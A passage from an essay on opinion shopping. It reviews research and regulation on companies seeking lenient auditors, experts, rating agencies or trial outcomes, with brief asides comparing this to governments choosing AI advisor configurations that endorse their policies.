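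English civil courts have a stronger tool than the SEC. Nobody can use expert evidence in a case without the court's permission, so the court can attach conditions to it. The leading case is *Edwards-Tubb v JD Wetherspoon* (2011). McKeown summarised it for Local Government Lawyer, and the Technology and Construction Court set it out in detail in *Coyne v Morgan & Anor* (2016).

Edwards-Tubb tripped in a kitchen belonging to the pub company J D Wetherspoon and said that the fall left him with chronic pain all over his body. Doctors found no physical cause. Before suing, he followed the official pre-action procedure and gave the company the names of three orthopaedic surgeons. The company didn't object to any of them, and one examined him and wrote a report. The company admitted liability, which left only the extent of his injury in dispute. When he sued, he relied on a report from a surgeon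 who had not been on the list. The new report mentioned that he had already seen another surgeon, and the company asked for the earlier report.

That report was privileged, so he had a legal right to keep it secret. The Court of Appeal left the right intact but required him to give it up if he wanted to use the second surgeon. Lord Justice Hughes accepted that people can have good reasons for wanting another expert, and that the first expert is not necessarily right. Courts should therefore usually allow a second opinion. However, an expert's main duty is to the court, and an expert's report should be the same whoever commissions it. He saw no good reason to keep the first report from the other side.

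An English judge who applies this condition can read the rejected opinion in full and compare it with its replacement. Investors who read a change report get at most a short description of the dispute, and only after the company has changed auditors. But the English rule works only if somebody can refuse the second opinion, and a minister needs nobody's permission to quote an AI system in parliament.

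In 2013 a court extended the rule to all fields of litigation, according to Maitland Chambers' *Adams & Ors v Allen & Overy & Ors* (2013). Judges can also refuse to allow a change of expert. According to HSF Kramer's *Permission to change experts only if good reason* (2012), the Court of Appeal held in *Guntrip v Cheney Coaches* that a party needs a good reason to change experts, and that an expert's change of mind is not enough by itself.

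The rule works less well on early or unwritten advice. Hughes thought that somebody who consults an expert privately before starting the pre-action procedure should usually be able to keep the advice secret. The rule is harder still to apply to spoken opinions. Nissen (2021) describes an investigator in *Rogerson v Eco Top Heat & Power Ltd*, a dispute over a hotel fire, who gave his views on the cause at a meeting with the defendant's solicitors. The only record was the solicitors' own note, which was privileged. In an earlier fire case that Nissen cites, the judge declined to order disclosure of all such notes, pointing out that they may not give the expert's actual words and can contain other confidential material. He saw at most a faint appearance of expert shopping, so his refusal may not apply to a case with stronger signs of it.

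### Moving the hiring decision to the audit committee

The official whose views Seamons recorded in 1974 admitted that companies tended to choose their auditors on the golf course or over dinner. He wanted companies to disclose how they chose, hoping this would push them to develop a proper process. The rule adopted that December required much less. Companies had to disclose facts such as the auditor's name and whether they had an audit committee, a group of board members who oversee the company's accounts. The SEC had been urging companies since 1972 to form such committees from outside directors, so that auditors would depend less on management.

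Congress went further in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. At companies listed on a stock exchange, a committee of independent directors must now appoint, pay and oversee the auditor, and resolve disagreements between the auditor and management about financial reporting. A finance director who dislikes the auditor's view of a transaction can no longer dismiss the firm on their own.

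This is weaker than assignment, in which someone other than the client chooses the advisor. The committee is still part of the company, and its members may want a clean opinion as much as the managers do. They also rely on managers for much of what they know about the auditor's work. Moving the decision to the committee probably helps most when managers want something that independent directors would be embarrassed to approve.

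### Informal soundings and other gaps

These rules still allow much opinion shopping, though it would take company records to show whether companies kept doing it. If a company repeated Broadview's search today, its change report would cover its consultation with the firm it hired but not the four refusals.

A company that keeps its auditor files no change report, even if it gets a favourable opinion from a rival firm and uses it to pressure its own auditor. Under AS 6105 the auditor will probably know about the rival's opinion, but investors won't. A company that does change auditors must report only disagreements between the people responsible for the accounts and those responsible for the audit report. If junior auditors raise an objection and their seniors drop it, the objection never becomes public.

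Informal inquiries are even harder to catch. A finance director can ask a partner at another firm, over lunch, how the firm generally treats research subsidiaries. AS 6105 covers spoken advice only if the accountant concludes that the company intends to use it as an important factor in a decision about a specific transaction. Its ban on hypothetical questions applies only to written reports. The director may not need to ask, because the standard generally lets firms state their views in newsletters, articles and speeches. A company can use these to work out which firm is likely to agree with it, and approach only that one.

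## What company records show about shopping for audit opinions

These gaps in the rules would matter little if shopping for opinions didn't work, and early research suggested that it didn't. Between 1982 and 1998, several studies of US companies compared the last opinion from a company's old auditor with the first from its new one. They found that companies tended to switch after a bad opinion, but their new auditors did not generally give them a better one. *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2014) reviews this work.

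The raw figures for 2004 to 2012 look similar. Choi and colleagues found that among companies with a going-concern opinion, 84% of those that kept their auditor got another one the next year, compared with 82% of those that switched. Switching looked even worse for companies with a clean opinion, because 11% of those that switched then received a going-concern opinion, compared with 5% of those that stayed.

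### The opinion a company would have received

If a company's finances have changed, last year's opinion is a poor guide to what its old auditor would have decided this year, so a before-and-after comparison can mislead. A company close to bankruptcy may get a going-concern opinion from its new auditor and still have lowered its chance of getting one by switching, because the old auditor was even more likely to give one. Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, therefore asked what opinion each company would have received if it had made the opposite choice about its auditor.

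Nobody can observe that opinion, so Lennox estimated it. He used a statistical model of how likely a company is to receive an unfavourable opinion, given last year's opinion and facts such as its profits, debts and size. In the model, these facts can count differently depending on whether the auditor is new. He then calculated each company's chance of an unfavourable opinion if it keeps its auditor (P0) and if it switches (P1). The difference, P0 − P1, is what the company stands to gain by switching. He tested whether companies with more to gain were more likely to switch, after allowing for other common reasons for switching, such as rapid growth.

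Three invented companies show how this differs from the older approach.

| Company | Last year's opinion | P0 (keeps auditor) | P1 (switches) | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Going-concern | 80% | 60% | Switches |
| B | Clean | 10% | 15% | Keeps its auditor |
| C | Clean | 5% | 9% | Switches to save on fees |

Company A will probably get another going-concern opinion, so a before-and-after comparison would probably count its switch as a failure, even though it lowered the company's risk by 20 percentage points. Switching raises Company C's risk by four points. If five companies like C switch for every one like A, the average effect of switching is zero, which hides A's gain. Company B never switches, so a study of switches leaves it out. In Lennox's method, A and B both count as evidence of shopping, because each made the choice that lowered its risk.

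Lennox studied UK companies from 1988 to 1994 and found that they would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite choices about whether to keep or replace their auditors. When he left out the companies that had kept their auditors, the data seemed to show no opinion shopping.

The method's main weakness is that it uses other companies with similar accounts to estimate what would have happened if a company had made the other choice. If companies that switch differ in some way that the accounts don't show, the estimate will be wrong.

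### Dismissals in the United States, 1996 to 1998

British companies did not have to tell the London Stock Exchange when they changed auditors. Stricter American disclosure rules might have explained why US studies had found no successful shopping. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, tested this by applying his method to 18,445 cases in which a US company kept its auditor and 828 in which it dismissed one. He left out resignations because the auditor had chosen to leave.

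New auditors were stricter than established ones with companies whose last opinion was clean, and more lenient with companies whose last opinion was unfavourable. The more a company stood to gain from a new auditor, the more likely it was to dismiss the old one, and the link was far too strong to be due to chance. The earlier studies had therefore missed opinion shopping because of their method, and the disclosure rules had not stopped it.

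Lennox estimated that shopping motivated 142 of the 828 dismissals, or 17%. Switching lowered the predicted risk of an unfavourable opinion by an average of 18 percentage points in these cases and raised it by an average of 1.7 points in the other 686. By these figures, the shoppers avoided about 26 unfavourable opinions and the other companies received about 12 extra. The net improvement across all the dismissals was less than two points, which is easy to miss.

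The 17% is less certain than the finding that shopping occurred. Lennox counted a dismissal as shopping whenever the model predicted a lower risk with a new auditor, so the 142 may include companies that wanted lower fees and happened to lower their risk. He could only partly check for this because only 163 companies gave a reason for the dismissal, most often a need for lower fees. Leaving out those 163 hardly changed the result.

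The timing of the dismissals also suggests that more than luck was involved. Companies that Lennox classed as shoppers dismissed their auditors an average of 49 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 105 days for the others. The shoppers may have waited until they were fairly sure of a bad opinion, spent longer looking for a compliant firm, or wanted to leave the new auditor less time to find problems. Lennox suggested that a ban on late changes of auditor would help in all three cases.

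### What audit committees did about it

Lennox took the audit committees' views from the companies' change reports. At companies that had a committee, the committee approved 38% of the shopping dismissals and 65% of the others.

A committee that didn't approve a dismissal may have objected to it or had no part in the decision. To tell these apart, Lennox looked at how often committees met. They met about as often at companies that shopped as at other companies of similar size, so he concluded that they had mostly taken part and objected.

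The companies dismissed their auditors anyway. Independent committee members were then more likely to leave, either because they didn't want to be associated with the dismissal or because managers pushed them out. Lennox couldn't count the dismissals that committees had blocked, because companies that kept their auditor disclosed nothing about the committee's role. His data also predate the 2002 law that gave committees the power to hire and dismiss auditors. But the data suggest that directors often recognised opinion shopping, which is some support for giving committees that power.

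### Companies in financial trouble

A company with healthy finances has little reason to shop for a going-concern opinion, so later researchers concentrated on weak ones. Chung, Sonu and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion shopping to avoid going concern audit opinion and subsequent audit quality*, applied Lennox's method to about 3,560 distressed US companies (those that had reported a loss or negative cash flow from operations). The American Accounting Association's press release on the study, *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019), reports that an estimated 57% of the companies shopped. Of these, 16% received going-concern opinions, compared with 28% of the rest.

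The 57% is the share of distressed companies that did whatever the model predicted would lower their risk, whether that meant switching auditors or staying. Most companies keep their auditor in any given year, often out of habit or to avoid the cost of a change, and each one counts as a shopper if staying also had the lower predicted risk. The figure therefore doesn't show that most distressed companies went looking for a friendly auditor, and it can't be compared with Lennox's 17%, which covers only dismissals.

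Among 142 companies that filed for bankruptcy, 45% of the shoppers had received clean opinions, compared with 19% of the others. A warning would have been correct for all of these companies, so better financial health among the shoppers is a less likely explanation for the difference. But the sample is small, and the shoppers' failures may have been harder to foresee.

Chung and colleagues found that the harm came mainly from companies that switched auditors. These companies had more missed failures and more often had to restate their accounts, meaning they corrected figures they had already published. Companies that shopped but kept their auditor were no more likely to restate than non-shoppers. The researchers' explanation is that a new auditor is easier to pressure because it has spent money learning the business and needs to keep the client long enough to earn it back. The switchers tended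 to go to firms outside the Big 4, the four largest accounting firms. The audit firms that took on the most of these clients also did poorer work for their other clients.

In their 2014 working paper, the same four researchers had tried to establish why companies switch auditors. If a company switches only because it honestly thinks its auditor is too pessimistic, the rest of its accounts shouldn't get worse afterwards. Choi and colleagues classed 1,004 of 2,524 switches as shopping, and found that those companies' accounts got worse. The companies restated them more often, and their earnings depended more on discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that rests on managers' judgement rather than on cash. They also paid their new auditors about 6% more than other switching companies did. If the higher fees had paid for extra work on risky clients, the accounts should have improved.

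Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, found that companies shopped to avoid going-concern opinions before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but found no such shopping between 2005 and 2011. However, their later sample consisted of companies that started the year with a Big 4 auditor, and fewer than 1% of these received a going-concern opinion, so few had any reason to shop. *Do publicly traded companies engage in opinion shopping* looked at distressed US companies between 2004 and 2015 and found that those with going-concern opinions did shop successfully for clean ones. On balance, shopping to avoid going-concern opinions seems to have survived the 2002 reforms among weak companies, as theory would predict.

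### Keeping a compliant auditor

Company B in the table never changes its auditor, so it never files a change report, but it may still be shopping for an opinion. If its managers have worked out that any other firm would be harder on them, they are choosing their auditor for its opinion, just as company A is.

The evidence that companies shop for opinions by keeping their auditors is weaker. Newton and colleagues, who studied opinions about companies' internal controls, looked separately at companies that stood to gain by staying with their auditors. One version of their measure showed shopping among these companies on average, and the other did not. One simple explanation for the finding that staying does little damage to the accounts is that many of the companies the model counts as shoppers weren't shopping.

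Keeping a compliant AI advisor could be a more serious problem than switching to one. A ministry might stay with an old model because the newer version endorses its policies less often. A rule that applied only when a deployer changed its advisor's configuration would not cover this case.

### New partners and new offices

A company can also keep its audit firm but get the firm to replace the partner who leads the audit. Enron did something similar when its managers pressured Arthur Andersen into removing Carl Bass from the account. Bass, who had questioned some of Enron's practices, belonged to the small group of partners who settled Andersen's position on difficult accounting questions.

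Chen, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?*, tell this story and test whether it is typical. They used data from China, where the partners in charge must sign the audit report, so outsiders can see when one is replaced. They applied Lennox's method to 11,919 observations from 1998 to 2012 and concluded that companies did shop successfully for partners. Companies had more success if they were important to the audit firm's income, and less if the audit firm was a partnership rather than a corporation. When a company's opinion improved after a change of partner, the incoming partner had a record of giving clean opinions more often than the outgoing one. Successful shoppers also had lower earnings quality, meaning their reported profits were a less reliable guide to their performance.

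China was a likely place to find this. Chen, Peng and colleagues describe fierce competition for clients, a low risk of lawsuits against auditors, and audit firms that struggled to hold their partners to one standard. In Spain, *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found successful shopping between audit firms but none between partners. How well a firm controls its own partners probably matters a great deal.

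US companies sometimes move their audit from one office of an audit firm to another. Chen, Francis and Hou studied these moves between 2000 and 2017 and found that companies used them successfully to avoid going-concern opinions. Hou notes that a change of office, unlike a change of firm, can happen "under the radar", in a Smith School of Business article about the research, *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?*

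Yet their results are the strongest evidence that shopping can be honest. Successful shopping was more common among companies at low risk of bankruptcy, for which a going-concern opinion is more likely to be a false alarm. These companies tended to choose offices that rarely gave false alarms, and they later had higher earnings quality than companies whose shopping failed. An earlier version of the study, *Same-Firm Audit Office Switches, Opinion Shopping and Earnings Quality*, found a stronger effect for moves to larger offices and to offices that specialised in the client's industry. Hou gives the example of a financial institution in Alberta that chose an auditor in Toronto, Canada's financial centre, for its greater expertise.

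This fits the theory that companies sometimes replace an auditor because they know more than the auditor does. The earnings quality comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because companies that still get a bad opinion after moving were probably in worse shape to begin with. The results on bankruptcy risk and false alarms are more convincing. A large firm also has its own reasons to stop a client from shopping among its offices for a better opinion, which a small firm desperate for clients may lack. Hou still thinks companies should have to disclose office changes.

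Changing an AI advisor's system prompt is like changing the partner or office that handles an audit within the same audit firm. The public sees the same model name, as investors see the same firm name, but what shapes the answer may be quite different. Knowing which model a ministry used would therefore reveal little about whether the ministry had shopped for the answer it wanted.

### Accounting treatments and internal controls

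A company may be sure of a clean opinion and still want an auditor who will let it report higher profits. In a European Corporate Governance Institute paper, Mark DeFond, Jieying Zhang and Yuping Zhao looked for evidence of this in changes to accounting estimates. A company that decides its machines will last ten years instead of five, for example, can spread their cost over more years and report a higher profit now. Such estimates are hard to check, so auditors can reasonably disagree about them. A company that changes one must also disclose the exact effect on its earnings.

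The researchers collected these disclosures from 1,528 US companies that changed auditors at least once between 2004 and 2015. Companies made a voluntary change that raised profits in 2.0% of company-years in the three years before a switch, and in about 4.5% in the three years after. Changes that lowered profits did not become more common, and neither did changes forced by outside events such as a court settlement. This makes it unlikely that a new auditor simply prompts a general review of the estimates.

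Many of the profit-raising changes appear to have been unjustified, since companies that made them after a switch were more likely to restate their profits downwards later, and their shares did worse. The changes were also more common when the company had dismissed its auditor in the last quarter of the year or had reported a disagreement with it, so readers of the change report had a useful warning. The researchers couldn't tell whether the new auditors had knowingly accepted unjustified changes or were too new to the business to recognise them. Lennox (1998), in *Bankruptcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure*, had already found in UK data that switching makes audit reports less accurate because new auditors are less well informed. A client may therefore get what it wants from an honest auditor. *Management Science* has since published what appears to be a later version of the study of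 estimates, *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Auditors Who Allow Them to Opportunistically Report Positive News*.

Newton and colleagues found that some companies also shop for opinions on their internal controls, the checks meant to keep errors out of their accounts. Auditors of larger US companies have had to give this opinion since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. One material weakness is enough for an adverse opinion, but a significant deficiency is not. This opinion is worth shopping for because the line between the two is a matter of judgement, and because outsiders, who can often see that a company is running out of money, have almost no way to discover weak controls except from the auditor.

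Using data from 2005 to 2011, Newton and colleagues found that companies successfully shopped for audit opinions, mainly in cities where audit firms competed closely. The evidence was much stronger for auditor dismissals in the second half of the year, when companies have a better idea of the opinion they will get. It was weaker for companies that only moved from one Big 4 firm to another. The result on competition agrees with Skreta and Veldkamp's model of credit ratings, in which more agencies mean more chances to find a flattering rating. It also suggests that a wide choice of AI models would not by itself protect the public from a ministry that shops for one that endorses its policy.

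### Deterred switches and refused requests

It is much harder to tell whether disclosure rules reduced shopping. In the data, a company that decides against switching auditors because it would have to report a disagreement looks like any other company that kept its auditor. There is some reason to think such companies exist. Lennox cites a 1982 study by Smith and Nichols, which found that share prices fell when a change report revealed a disagreement, so managers who own shares could lose money if their company reported one. But the rules applied to all SEC-registered companies at once, so there is no similar group of exempt companies for comparison.

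The period after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is the nearest thing to a test of reform. According to the American Accounting Association, opinion shopping among distressed companies fell sharply from 2004 to 2006, then returned to its earlier level. It is unclear what caused the fall, because new inspections of audit firms, stronger audit committees and the first opinions on internal controls all came within a few years of each other.

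Company records also leave out failed searches. Broadview was refused four times, but it would appear in them as a single change of auditor. If the last firm had refused too, and Broadview had given up, it would have appeared as a company content with its auditor. All these studies measure how often companies ended up with the auditor that suited them, not how many tried or how many firms each one asked. They also cannot show what managers were thinking, which would take emails or testimony.

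Lennox had to estimate the opinion a company would have received from the auditor it didn't choose, but an investigator looking into an AI advisor may be able to test the rejected option directly. If a ministry has kept its old system prompts and documents, and the model is still available, the investigator can put the same question to a rejected configuration many times and see how often it would have endorsed the policy.

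## What happened when advisors were rotated, assigned or bound in advance

Disclosure rules leave clients free to choose their advisors, and nobody knows how many searches for a favourable advisor those rules have deterred. Regulators have also tried three remedies that limit this freedom. Rotation makes a client replace its advisor after a fixed period. Assignment lets somebody else choose the advisor. Registration in advance makes people file their question and method before they see any answer. The evidence on assignment is the strongest because it includes a randomised field experiment in Gujarat, India.

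### Rotating partners and rotating firms

A rotation rule can apply to the partner who leads an audit or to the whole audit firm. The United States has required a new lead partner every five years since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and a 2006 EU directive required one every seven years. Changing the partner is fairly cheap because the firm keeps its files and most of the staff who know the client, but the firm still wants to keep the client's fees.

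The EU went further in 2014. Listed companies, banks and insurers must now change audit firms after ten years, according to FM Magazine's *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* (2014). A company can keep the same firm for up to 20 years if it puts the audit out to tender and selects that firm again, or for up to 24 years if two firms audit it jointly.

In August 2011 the PCAOB asked for comments on a similar rule for American companies (Posner 2011, *PCAOB Votes to Issue Concept Release Regarding Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation*). Its inspectors kept finding poor audits, and it suspected that some auditors were putting managers' interests before investors'. According to JD Supra's *PCAOB Solicits Comments*, the case for rotation is that a firm could no longer turn each new client into a long-term source of income.

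Suppose an audit firm earns $2 million a year from a client and expects to keep it for another 20 years. If the firm refuses a clean opinion, it risks losing $40 million. Under a ten-year limit with two years left, it risks only $4 million. But a firm just starting its ten years risks $20 million, and Chung and colleagues thought that new auditors were the easiest to pressure. Rotation also does nothing about what the PCAOB's chair, James Doty, called "the fundamental conflict of the audit client paying the auditor", quoted in Cooley's *PCAOB Nixes Mandatory Auditor Rotation*.

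The proposal met heavy opposition. According to the Journal of Accountancy, Congress's audit office had already concluded in 2003 that rotation might not be the most efficient way to make auditors independent, and one PCAOB board member had "serious doubts" that it was practical or worth the cost. Companies and auditors argued that it would lower audit quality and override boards of directors. *The Return of the Activist PCAOB?*, published by Financial Executives International, a trade body that testified against the idea, describes a congressman accusing the board of having an activist agenda. NYSSCPA's *PCAOB chair says board won’t push on audit rotation* reports that Doty told the SEC in February 2014 that the PCAOB had no active project on term limits.

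The evidence doesn't clearly show that audit firm rotation, which the PCAOB gave up, is a good remedy. A research review for ICAS, the Scottish institute of chartered accountants, found some signs that rotation makes auditors look more independent, but inconclusive evidence that it improves their work.

Italy requires rotation of both audit firms and audit partners, so researchers can estimate the effect of changing firms after accounting for changes of partner. According to Federsel's *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (2024), Horton and colleagues (2021) did this with Italian data from 2006 to 2012 and found that only partner rotation improved audits. One plausible reason is that a new partner looks at the accounts afresh while the firm keeps its knowledge of the client. However, such studies usually have to infer audit quality from the accounts, and this one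 covers only Italy.

South Korea has also tried both rotation and assignment. *Mandatory audit firm rotation and Big4 effect on audit quality* (Choi, Lim and Mali, 2017) reports that the country required audit partner rotation from 2000 and audit firm rotation from 2006. Asia Business Daily's *Conflicts Arise Over Periodic Auditor Appointment System* says that accounting scandals continued despite a rule that companies change auditors every six years, and that the country turned to assigning auditors as a last resort. The continued scandals are weak evidence against rotation, because nobody knows how many there would have been without it.

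### Whether rotation gives clients a new chance to shop

A company that has to replace its auditor still chooses the next one. Critics can fairly object that rotation gives the company a regular opportunity to look for a more lenient auditor, and an innocent explanation for the change. Investors who might otherwise wonder why the company dismissed its auditor have no reason to when the law required it.

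Rotation may also widen the choice of auditors. ECMI's *Study on the Audit Directive* explains that the EU wanted more competition in a market that the Big 4 dominate, and Newton and colleagues found that companies shopped mainly in cities where audit firms competed closely. It is less clear whether rotation does increase competition. *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* points out that rotation could help smaller firms win clients, but could also favour large firms with more to spend on attracting them.

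On the other hand, rotation affects clients that disclosure rules miss, because a company that keeps a compliant auditor would eventually have to give it up. A fixed date also makes it harder for a company to time a switch to its advantage. The companies Lennox classed as shoppers tended to dismiss their auditors late in the financial year. A company that must choose its next auditor years ahead knows much less about what it will need. However, the EU's limit is a maximum, so a company can still switch early.

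Studies of average audit quality can't settle this. A better test would apply Lennox's method only to forced changes of auditor, to see whether companies pick successors that are more lenient than the other firms they could have hired. The closest thing to one comes from Gujarat, where environmental auditors could serve a plant for at most three years in a row and the plant chose the next auditor.

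### Randomly assigned auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court set up the audit scheme in 1996 because government inspections were failing to control pollution. Each year, plants with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times, measured their air and water pollution, and reported to the state's pollution control board. Auditors were subject to the three-year limit, had to renew their certificates every two years, and could lose them for inaccurate reports.

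*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards didn't work. Before the experiment, auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). Properly auditing a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably inventing at least some of their readings. An auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more work from the same plant or others.

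The researchers worked with the pollution control board and covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund, not the plant, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
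- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors had no warning. The researchers then had both reported and true pollution levels for both groups. The first two rows of the table cover all pollutants and follow from the study's regression estimates. The last two cover readings of dust and soot from boilers that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

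| | Plant hired the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Within the limit, according to engineers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Dust just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust just under the limit, according to engineers | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Under the new one, they did so for about 5%, a fall of 81%. The old reports were especially misleading about dust, with auditors reporting only 7% of plants over the limit while the engineers found 59%. The cluster of readings just under the limit suggests that auditors wanted to clear plants without making them look suspiciously clean. Some clustering remained under the new system, so false reporting had not ended.

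Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore came at least partly from changing who hired the firms and who checked their work, not just from finding more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new system, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This makes sense because accurate reports were likely to bring a heavy penalty mainly for the dirtiest plants. The board threatened to close a plant or had its power cut off in over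 70% of cases when pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit. The size of the average fall depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped.

The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that each depended on the others. Without re-measurement, an auditor could take the higher fee and still misreport, or a plant could bribe the auditor. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would benefit auditors even with re-measurement. Two non-randomised comparisons suggest that checking and pay may each have had some effect of their own. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began,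 and auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked at one ordinary plant became more accurate at others.

The experiment also lasted only two years, and the engineers might have started colluding with auditors if it had gone on longer. Around 30% of the plants submitted no audit in a given year, but correcting for this barely changed the main result. The reform cost an estimated $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, but Duflo and colleagues call these figures "far from definitive".

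Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor the regulator can choose one, and according to J-PAL the plant pays a fixed price.

India's national rules are less clear about who assigns auditors. The Environment Audit Rules that the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August say that auditors will be assigned to specific projects at random, but another clause lets them work "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company responsible for the project). The rules leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) describes the rules as letting companies hire their own auditors, and reports that almost half the posts at state pollution boards are vacant. If companies can hire and pay their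 auditors, and the boards can't act on what the auditors find, the national scheme will lack much of what the experiment tested.

### South Korea's assigned auditors

Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor. South Korea had been a partial exception since 1995, when it introduced a system under which a regulator assigned auditors to companies preparing to sell shares to the public. *The Effect Of Changes In The Audit Systems On Earnings Management* compared 83 of these companies with three other groups and found that the 83 manipulated their reported profits less.

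South Korea extended auditor assignment to many more listed companies under a law that took effect in 2018. A company chooses its own auditor for six years, then the regulator appoints one for the next three. The first regular appointments covered 2020 to 2022. The three-year term is a sensible change from the yearly audits in Gujarat, because a financial auditor needs time to learn a company's business.

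Researchers disagree about whether assigning auditors worked. Kim and Kim found that companies with assigned auditors had better financial reporting, judged mainly by how much the companies smoothed their profits from year to year. So did *주기적 감사인 지정기업과 자유수임 기업의 감사품질 및 지정기간 종료의 효과*, a Korean study that compared the change in audit quality at these companies with the change at companies that still chose their own auditors. But *주기적 지정제도의 3년간 성과에 관한 연구*, which covered listed companies from 2017 to 2022, found that audit quality fell on average after assignment. It rose only at companies whose previous auditor had served for about six years or more.

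How long the old auditor had served may partly explain why these results differ. An assigned auditor is more independent but starts out knowing less about the company. An auditor who has served for only a year or two is still fairly independent, so replacing them adds little independence and loses some knowledge of the company. There may be much more to gain from replacing one who has served for ten years. The Korean study recommends assigning auditors only to companies that have kept the same one for six years, which would combine assignment with rotation.

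Companies argue that the benefit comes from changing auditors, whoever chooses the new one. Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reports that discretionary accruals at companies due for assignment fell from 0.016 in 2018 to zero in 2019, before the new auditors arrived. Auditors also demanded more corrections that year. The outgoing auditors were probably stricter because they knew another firm would soon examine their work. If so, ordinary rotation might work as well. But an auditor probably has more to fear from a successor that the client did not choose, and these figures can't separate the effect of assignment from that of rotation.

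Cost is a more serious problem. Average audit fees for listed companies more than doubled within five years, from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million, according to an industry survey in Asia Business Daily's *"Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years*. Assignment didn't cause all of the increase, because the same law set standard audit hours and tightened the rules on internal controls. But companies complained that they had to pay whatever their assigned firm demanded. A client that can't refuse its auditor has little power to bargain, a problem that Gujarat's flat fee solved.

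South Korea also has no equivalent of the engineers, so researchers there infer audit quality from patterns in the accounts, which measure the truth much less directly than a second water sample does.

### The plan to assign credit rating agencies

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress directed the SEC to study a system in which a public body would assign a rating agency to each structured finance product, an investment built from a pool of mortgages or other loans. The requirement is in Section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act (2010), known as the Franken Amendment. According to Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, the SEC then had to set up this system unless it decided that an alternative would serve the public better.

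The SEC reported back in December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick, it considered an assignment system, changes to an existing programme under one of its conflict-of-interest rules, and new ways of paying agencies to encourage accuracy. It recommended a roundtable where supporters and critics could discuss the study, without choosing between the options, and it never adopted assignment. The statute made this easy because the duty to assign agencies depended on the SEC's own judgement of the alternatives.

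Assignment would have stopped issuers from collecting several ratings and publishing the best. Keeping the assigned agencies accurate would have been harder. In Gujarat the engineers could check a reading within days, and the researchers could adjust an auditor's pay within a year. A rating forecasts whether a borrower will repay, so it may take years of defaults to show which agency was careless. Policy advice is also hard to check quickly, since the effects of closing a clinic, for example, may take years to appear.

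### Registering medical trials in advance

A client can also shop for an answer by keeping the same advisor and changing the method. In a medical trial, researchers might measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and a dozen other outcomes, then report the most favourable one as the main result. A useless drug with a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on each of ten independent outcomes has a 22% chance of appearing beneficial on at least one.

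Registration is meant to prevent this by having researchers publicly state a trial's primary outcome, the main measure by which readers should judge it, before they know the results. A 1997 US law created a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, for this and other details.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease and related conditions, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, but all of the later ones had.

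| Effect on the primary outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 | 2 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

The share of trials that found a benefit fell from 57% to 8%. Chance alone would very rarely produce so large a difference. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than their main one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, about half could have claimed success, close to the earlier rate.

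But Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall. Every registered trial in the sample was recent, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an added benefit. The institute had become more involved in running its trials, and journals had tightened their reporting standards. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations. For example, a drop in placebo comparisons would have made benefits harder to show, but researchers used them about as often in both periods.

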